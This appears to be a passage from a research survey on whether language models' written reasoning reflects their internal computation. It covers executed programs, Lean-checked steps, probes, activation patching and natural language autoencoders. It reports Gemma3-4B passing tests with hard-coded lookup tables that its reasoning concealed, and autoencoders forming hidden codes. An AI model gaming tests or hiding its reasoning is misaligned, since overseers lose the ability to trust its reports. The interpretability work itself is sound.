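*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to planning, family relationships and general knowledge. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes that a pear has a density of 0.6 and water has a density of 1, along with a rule for comparing them. A solver applies the rule and returns "No". The solver takes the two densities as given, so it would not detect a wrong figure from the model's memory.

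In a later version of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 72.3% of GSM8K this way and 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Codex had to predict the result of its program instead of having Python run it, accuracy fell by 50.8 points, so even a correct program didn't reliably give it the right answer without an interpreter.

The guarantee covers only the code. The programs also contain comments, which the interpreter ignores, and Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code. A comment could read "add the bread" above a line that subtracts it. The code can also reach a correct answer through false premises. The model correctly answered whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the statement that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

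### Why the model wrote that program

Running a program shows how its output was computed, but not why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing stage "is still opaque". If a model has already recalled that the answer is 17, it can write `answer = 20 - 3`, and the interpreter will return 17.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a real case of this kind. Gemma3-4B, a small model, learned to pass programming tests by writing lookup tables of the expected outputs. Its programs passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. The model's chain of thought often contained only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. Changes to the training made the model describe the table more often but didn't necessarily stop it from using one.

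*TRUE* (2026) makes it harder to hide a known answer in an explanation. Each explanation must list the operations without giving any intermediate values or the final answer, and a separate verifier carries them out using only the explanation. This can show that the listed steps are enough to solve the problem, but the model may still have solved it another way and written suitable steps afterwards.

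Newer systems mix prose and code more freely, which weakens the original guarantee. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the model writes code, receives the output and continues reasoning, with earlier variables still available. The model then writes the final answer itself, so it can disregard what the code returned. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls this failure "Tool Ignored" and looks for it by checking whether the code returned a correct result.

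Important steps may also never reach the interpreter. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models often derive an equation in prose and use code only to solve it. If the equation is wrong, the code can run correctly and still give a wrong answer. Chain of Code, a method covered in the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lets a language model imitate the execution of code that an interpreter can't run, so the result depends on the model again.

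### Fidelity to the problem

Writing typed steps from the start removes one translation, but the program still has to match the problem. If the model mistakes a $5 discount for the price of a loaf, every later step can still be well-typed. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) makes this point about checking code against a typed description written by the same model. The description is "the model's own formalization", so it can contain the same errors as the code.

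More expressive formats have the same weakness. *PCRLLM* (2025) has the model write the premises, rule and conclusion of each logical step, which lets a program check each inference but doesn't show that the premises match the problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trains models to write Lean directly. These models still produced formal statements that didn't match the original problems, so training uses another model to filter them out.

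### What the restricted form costs

A system can enforce a format through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would break the rules and picks among the rest. This could stop a model from adding 12 dollars to 5 items, but not from subtracting $5 when it should add it, because both operations are well-typed. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) states that constrained decoding "can only exclude ill-typed programs". In Perrier's experiment, enforcing a rigid grammar reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 48.9%.

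Asking for a format may lower accuracy more than blocking the tokens that would break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately in six models with downloadable weights. Instructions to use a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models tested lost almost no accuracy from the instructions. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that blocking does no harm when the prompt and the expected format stay the same, but in practice it can. In *The Format Tax*, one commercial model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59.4 points when XML, another structured format, was enforced, and by only 2.7 when it was just requested.

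The loss in accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. On difficult competition problems, Fan found that JSON made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.7% with it and 89.3% without. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached its output limit. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and a larger output limit didn't remove the loss. For the smallest models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of "wrong answer, valid schema", an incorrect answer that still passes a format check.

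Letting the model reason freely and write the JSON afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues also found this effective. For tracing reasoning, however, it brings back the original problem, because the typed text becomes a translation of earlier prose and can omit or silently repair parts of it.

A narrow type system also rejects sound reasoning. If Dana has $12 and apples cost $3 each, she can buy 12 ÷ 3 = 4 apples, but Perrier's rules forbid dividing by dollars. Perrier estimates that only 40% to 60% of correct answers came with a complete typed proof. The others included implicit steps and appeals to common sense, which these types can't express.

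Full Lean is far more expressive but harder to write. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) required a model to follow its prose reasoning with a complete Lean proof. Only 13.77% of attempts passed on one set of logic problems, and 4.35% on another. The proofs that compiled were typically a single automatic tactic that bore little resemblance to the prose. Answer accuracy and the soundness of the reasoning both got worse.

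### Pairing each sentence with a Lean step

The model can instead write prose and Lean side by side. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) used this approach to train models that check proofs written in English. Claude models, mostly Sonnet 5, received a theorem and wrote a numbered proof in which each sentence had its own Lean step. If Lean rejects a step, the pairing shows which sentence it belongs to.

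Here is how the procedure would label a false proof about an even number n:

| Sentence | Lean step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Since n is even, n = k + k for some k." | `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h` | correct |
| "So n² is divisible by 8." | `have h8 : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 := ⟨k ^ 2, by rw [hk]; ring⟩` | incorrect |
| "Hence n² is divisible by 4." | `have h4 : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 := dvd_trans (by norm_num) h8` | incorrect |

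By convention, every step after the first failure counts as incorrect, so the last sentence does too, even though it is true and follows from the one before.

Claude never saw Lean's response, so that it could not use the error messages to repair its mistakes silently, as happens in a compile-and-retry loop. A second model call examined each failure and decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the Lean syntax. It could try once to repair the syntax, without changing the mathematics. It also checked that the sentences in successful proofs matched the Lean code. This pairing of sentences and code resembles a presentation, since each sentence is linked to a formal object. But Claude wrote both, so the link is only as reliable as Claude's translation and the second call's check.

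The resulting collection has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labeled steps. To test an earlier, unfiltered version, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 look for errors in a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Many sound steps had failed because of how Claude wrote them in Lean.

They then removed the proofs whose first failure was classed as a formalization problem, such as misuse of an automatic tactic. Some noise remained, since Opus 5 had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest remaining categories. A Lean success was therefore a much more trustworthy label for the prose than a Lean failure.

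Even noisy labels were useful for training. After training, Qwen3-4B, a small model that saw only the English sentences, labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same training with human labels from another dataset reached 60.3%. On four outside benchmarks, the Lean-trained model did better on three and trailed by 8.1 points on the fourth, which is more lenient about missing justifications. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, slightly above the 32.4% expected from a random choice.

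## Finding the internal state that carries a displayed step

To find out whether the network itself held the information that a displayed step expresses, researchers have to search its activations.

### How to search

For the step "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4", a search might go like this:

1. State exactly what the step expresses. Here it is a relation between 4 and n², or equivalently a value, since n² leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4.
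2. Choose token positions and layers. Once the model has printed "4", that token is part of its input, so finding 4 in later activations may only show that the model read its own text. The activations just before "divisible by 4" are more informative.
3. Look for a state that varies with the information, for example by comparing prompts in which n is even with prompts in which n is odd.
4. Rule out accidents. Some prompts should say "n is twice an integer" and others "n is not even", so that the word "even" no longer gives away the answer.

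A twenty-token step in a 32-layer model has 640 activations. If each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 32 would pass. Researchers should therefore choose the location using one set of prompts and confirm the result on another.

### Reading a state

A *linear probe* turns an activation x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Researchers fit the weights w and the number b to activations with known labels. They keep the probe simple so that it detects information already in the activations instead of computing it. Even a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labeling of 1,000 typical examples, including a random one, so only its accuracy on new examples is meaningful.

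A probe can succeed on new examples by memorizing words, because new examples often contain the same words as the old ones. A *control task* tests for this. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "even" and 0 for "prime", and train a second probe to predict these labels. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first probe's result is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

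Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with the right baseline. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed models for the contents of seven boxes, each holding up to three objects. When all the boxes are full, the text mentions 21 objects but each box holds only three, so a probe that always answers "not present" is right 18 times out of 21, or 86% of the time. The paper warns that its own accuracy measure can overstate a probe's performance for this reason. In Llama-3.1-70B, it found no consistent record of all the boxes at the final token. The information could still have been elsewhere, since a model can retrieve it from earlier positions.

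The *logit lens* converts an activation from a middle layer into token scores, which the model normally does only after its last layer. It needs no training. If "Texas" scores highly before the model prints "Austin", the model may have worked out the state first. The method works best for things that a single token can name. No single token means "4 divides n²", and a high score for "4" could come from many other facts about 4. An NLA can return whole sentences, but it has its own problems.

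Researchers can also search without deciding in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* converts an activation x into a long list h of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Its training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The label is an interpretation, and the autoencoder can miss information that the network spreads over many features.

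### Changing a state

*Activation patching* tests whether a state has an effect. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the model continue. Suppose both prompts ask for the remainder when n² is divided by 4, but n is even in one, so the right answer is 0, and odd in the other, so the right answer is 1. If copying an activation from the odd run into the even run makes the model answer 1, that activation carries information the model can use.

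Copying a whole activation also copies everything else in it, possibly including the word "odd". Patching a single feature is more specific, but it can create a combination that never occurs in normal use. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, because any large disturbance might change the answer. A patch with no effect is also hard to interpret, since the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

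### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they built an *attribution graph*, a map of which features contributed to which others on this prompt. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the method uses a *transcoder*, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder and is trained to reproduce the output of the model's multilayer perceptrons using more interpretable features. Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a *replacement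 model*. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.

For each prompt, the method adds "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original, and it keeps the original attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum, to which an earlier feature s with activation aₛ contributes aₛ × w, where w is the total weight of the direct connections between the two features. If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 1. A program then removes the minor nodes, which typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its size and reduces how much of the behavior it explains by 20%.

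In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", skipping the "Texas" step. The labels are approximate. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

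They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the prompt never mentions California or Sacramento, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state they swapped in. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the two-step route and how much through the shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe research in which removing questions that models could answer by such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

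The prompt left Haiku no room to write out its steps. If it had written "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin", the "Texas" features would be a good candidate for the internal object that the first clause refers to. But a model that has already written "Texas" can read it back from the text, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether Haiku still relied on the same features.

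### What attribution graphs leave out

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still reach them by different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

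Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. So the Sacramento result is good evidence about that prompt, but it does not establish how often the method would find the state behind an arbitrary step.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on option B in the prompt, but it doesn't explain how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

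*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step and uses the graphs to check whether the steps are correct, not whether they are faithful.

### Which property belongs to which object

Suppose a text says that n is even and m is odd. A probe might find "n", "m", "even" and "odd" in the activations, but it would find the same four items if n were odd and m even. To recover the claim, researchers also need to know how the model connects each property to its object. This is called the *binding problem*. In Lean, the term `Even n` shows the connection because n is the argument of `Even`, but an activation has no labeled place for an argument.

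Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that it marks each pair with a shared *binding ID*, a vector added to the activations of both members:

- activation for a name = vector for that name + name ID of its pair
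- activation for a country = vector for that country + country ID of its pair

To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country whose ID matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the IDs by averaging over many texts. The names and countries vary, so their contributions cancel out and the difference between the first and second ID remains. They then used this difference to swap the IDs within a text, without changing the words. These are the results for LLaMA 30B, with accuracy measured against the original text:

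| IDs swapped | First person | Second person | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | not applicable |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

Swapping the IDs on one side made the model connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sides restored the original pairs, so the intervention probably did not just damage the activations.

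Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, but the mechanism was different for one question-answering task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It estimates the ID vectors from half of the entities and applies them to the other half, so a successful swap can't depend on memorized names.

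A later paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), found that part of the activation records the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that this affects how the model binds them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two mechanisms in addition to the one based on position. In one, the model finds the group that contains the name in the question, and in the other, it uses a pointer from the answer back to that same answer. A search for only one kind of binding could therefore miss the connection between n and "even".

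### Reading out whole propositions

Some researchers train probes to recover a complete claim. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts about beakers whose contents change. The researchers described each possible state of a beaker in a sentence giving the amount and color of its contents. They encoded these sentences with a language model and trained a classifier to pick the state that best matched the activations for that beaker. This method avoids much of the binding problem because the researchers specified which tokens belonged to which beaker.

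Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed *propositional probes*, which find pairs of related items in a text without being given them in advance. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes detect the names and occupations separately, then match them by comparing a part of the model's activations that is similar for bound items. This gives `WorksAs(Greg, nurse)` and `WorksAs(Laura, physicist)`. The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In some tests, a malicious instruction or a bias led the model to contradict the text, but the probes still recovered the facts stated in the text.

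The output looks like a typed statement because the researchers supplied the types, choosing a fixed list of relations and possible values. The probes could not detect a relation missing from that list, such as divisibility.

### Activations from a written solution

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took activations from written chains of thought on GSM8K word problems. They then ran each problem again, prompting only for the answer, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one from a single token of the chain of thought.

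Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the written solution had been wrong.

The 99.5% figure comes from a search over every token in about half of the layers, which allows roughly 2,400 patches for a 150-token solution. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still worked. If a problem had 20 successful patches and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 random vectors would work is 1 − 0.793²⁰ ≈ 99%. The drop from 100% to 20.7% for individual patches is therefore more informative than the 99.5%.

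It is also unclear what the successful patches carried.

| Patches in Llama 3.1 8B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the first quarter of the solution | 33.6% |
| From the last quarter | 22.0% |
| From verbs | 41.8% |
| From numbers used in a calculation | 13.2% |
| Leading to a full written solution | 62.5% |
| Leading to a bare answer | 10.8% |

If the activations mainly carried calculated results, patches from late tokens and numbers should have done best. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the early tokens hold information for solving the task. Some of that information may be little more than a signal to write out the steps, which the direct prompt had told the model to skip. The late patches did best when the model had fewer than 25 tokens left to write, as expected if they carried something close to the answer. But this required searching at least 50 combinations of token and layer.

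In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) patched sparse autoencoder features instead of whole activations in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on GSM8K problems. In the larger model, patching features from chain-of-thought runs into runs without chain of thought made the correct answer more likely. With one autoencoder, swapping just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies its probability by about 25. The smaller model did not benefit reliably.

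These features are hard to connect to any displayed step. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked solutions to other problems, and the researchers took the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two conditions. The labels were also poor. Chen and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicted when its feature would be active, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The labels for the larger model's chain-of-thought features averaged 0.056. The experiment shows that worked examples change the network's state in a useful way, but it doesn't identify a state for a particular step.

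### When a word changes its meaning

The state behind a word can also change while the model reasons. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B on block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual terms. In one version, "attack" means "pick up". The renaming reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 33%.

The researchers made 15 versions with different replacement words and compared the activations for each word as the model reasoned. The activations for "attack" gradually became more similar to those for the words that meant "pick up" in the other versions, until the similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. Adding these later representations near the start of the reasoning raised accuracy to as much as 43%, so the change seems to help the model solve the puzzles.

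A probe trained on "attack" at the start of a chain of thought could misread the word later on, because its meaning may change along the way. In a Lean proof, by contrast, `Even` keeps the same definition throughout.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some models skip the written steps and feed a vector from their last layer back in as the next input. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two methods that do this, Coconut and CODI, each with two small base models and six reasoning vectors per problem.

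The researchers first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic problems, removing the vectors almost never changed the answers, so there was little point in looking for reasoning in those vectors. The vectors did matter for arithmetic.

In one problem, Carmen solves three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The logit lens showed 30, 40 and 70 in that order, though not in consecutive vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this search, requiring each step's inputs to appear before its result among the ten most likely tokens.

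| Solution searched for | Share of problems where found |
|---|---|
| Expected solution, model's answer correct | 65% to 93% |
| Expected solution, model's answer wrong | 24% to 36% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2% to 8% |

The last row is an important control, because a long enough list of likely tokens would contain almost any solution. The search also accepted numbers from the question as inputs to a step. Without these, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, whose vectors contained mostly intermediate results. In the second row, the expected solution was readable although the model answered wrongly, but the vectors contained an incorrect solution more strongly than the expected one.

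Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested whether a vector followed the quantity it seemed to represent by changing numbers in the question. For example, if Carmen solves six crosswords instead of three, the vector that showed 30 should show 60. For the most readable model, they could confirm a complete solution in 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to work for each step, and in 67% when all three had to. This rules out many coincidences, but it doesn't show that later calculations used the vector, because the test changes the question rather than the vector itself.

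Both methods train models on written solutions, which may be why the expected steps were easy to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models may be harder to interpret if they learn to reason in vectors without training on written solutions.

### Tasks with exactly known states

Formal structure has a clear use here, because it can supply the labels for a probe. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on a calculation with three inputs:

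s₁ = x₁

s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, s₂ is 22, and the answer is 39 because 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 and 89 mod 50 = 39. The arithmetic determines what the intermediate state should be, so nobody has to interpret a sentence to decide it.

A probe could read s₂ from all six reasoning vectors with nearly full confidence. Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and tried to restore the right answer by patching in activations from the correct run.

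| Position patched | Could a probe read s₂? | Accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | yes | up to 100% |
| Vector 1 | yes | about 80% |
| Vector 2 | yes | about 70% in earlier layers |
| Vectors 3 to 6 | yes | 0% |

The probe results alone don't show that some of the six vectors matter more than others, and the failed patches don't prove that the model ignores vectors 3 to 6. In another test, Liang and Pan let the answer position read from only one vector at a time, and any one of vectors 1 to 4 was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The patch at vector 3 may have failed because it left the wrong value in vectors 1 and 2, where the model could still read it. Neither test found much effect for vectors 5 and 6, so they are the best examples of states that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use.

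When a calculation had four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. A written solution could therefore list every value correctly and still include several steps with no matching state that their tools could find.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) generalizes this approach. It starts from an exact causal model of the process that generated the training text, then tests whether the language model has learned to represent the hidden variables in that process. The experiments use a simulated grid world whose whole causal structure is known.

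None of these experiments probed a theorem-proving model for its Lean proof state, but Lean would be a natural source of labels because it records the exact hypotheses and goal after every tactic. Researchers could collect proofs in which the text `Even n` is identical but n is an integer in some and a real number in others, then train a probe to distinguish the two cases from the activation at `Even n`. They would need to vary the variable names and the wording of the declarations to rule out shortcuts. Patching could then test whether the type information affects what the model does. If patching an activation from a real-number proof into an integer proof makes the model try to prove `8 ∣ n ^ 2` instead of looking for a counterexample, the activation carries information about the type that the model can use.

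## Putting internal states into words

Researchers use a probe to answer a question they have chosen in advance, such as whether n is an integer or a real number. Other methods generate text about an activation, so they can reveal information that nobody thought to look for. But fluent text can also contain claims that the activation doesn't support.

### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the method described by *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), researchers lightly retrain a copy of the model they want to study, using questions with known answers, for example about hidden instructions or nearby words. They then give the copy a question, such as "Is this text about an even number?", along with a placeholder token. If h is the activation and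 r is the vector at the placeholder after the second layer, the program replaces r with r + ‖r‖h/‖h‖, which adds h rescaled to the length of r. The oracle then writes its answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles with varied training also worked on unfamiliar tasks and matched or beat other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. However, a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up a story about memorable brand names.

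### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA explains a model's activations without being asked a question about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two models, both made from copies of the *target model*, the model whose activations the NLA explains.

The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, and it includes a special token. The program replaces that token's usual vector with the activation multiplied by a fixed factor. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, without ever receiving the text the target model was processing.

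The *reconstructor* receives only the text of those passages and turns it back into a vector. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the original activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through. A learned linear map plus a fixed offset converts the copy's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training tries to minimize the loss

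L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is its reconstruction.

Exact copies of the target model are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 has access only to the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain.

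Reinforcement learning then uses the reconstruction error as its training signal. For the open-weight models, each step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and the explanation earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. The program makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations that scored better than the others.
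4. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the original activation.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L/V,

where V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) from a text about an even number and (−0.6, 0.8) from a text about an odd number. Their mean is (0, 0.8), and each is 0.6 away from it, so V = 0.36.

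| Reconstructor | Estimate for even | Estimate for odd | Loss | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses the mean | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |
| After the warm start | (0.12, 0.8) | (−0.12, 0.8) | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| After training | (0.3, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.8) | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Perfect | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |

After training, this reconstructor recovers only half of the difference between even and odd, but its FVE is 0.75 because the loss squares the errors. The real NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and those for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining a written step of twenty tokens at one layer takes about 10,000 tokens.

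### Evidence that the text follows the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this state affected the rhyme, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original vector from the edited one to get Δ, and changed the activation at the line break to

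h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

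Adding a "mouse" vector might make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan, but another experiment makes this explanation less plausible. A user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's explanations and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't insert any odd number for it to repeat. A random vector had a smaller effect. However, the model's choice depended on small details of the setup, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

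In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that the Anthropic team released for four open-weight models. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the explanations named the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer couldn't have succeeded by restating a prompt, because these combined vectors didn't come from any text the model had read. The third word alone ("woman") doesn't explain the result either. In analogies where the verbalizer never named the fourth word from the third word's activation, it still did so from the combined vector 77% to 82% of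 the time.

### Testing for hidden codes

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true, so the verbalizer could use the order of its passages or an unusual choice of words as a code for the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but shortening also removes real information. The tests therefore gave little evidence of a code that depends on exact wording.

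A code based on meaning would survive all these changes. If an NLA always used "mouse" to mean a rabbit, a French translation would still mention a mouse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes by training small NLAs on templated stories and product listings, where every fact is known. In all five standard runs, the explanations contained false wording that the reconstructor relied on.

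Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. Where these codes occurred, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so a weaker reconstructor can't fully explain the drop. Denamganaï tried a similar swap with two of the released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the verbalizer and its reconstructor had developed some conventions of their own.

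### False details

An NLA's explanations often contain confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that didn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims in NLA explanations against the original text. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about specific details, such as quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore read the explanations mainly for themes and repeated claims. Repetition is weaker evidence than independent agreement, though, because neighboring activations contain much of the same information and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

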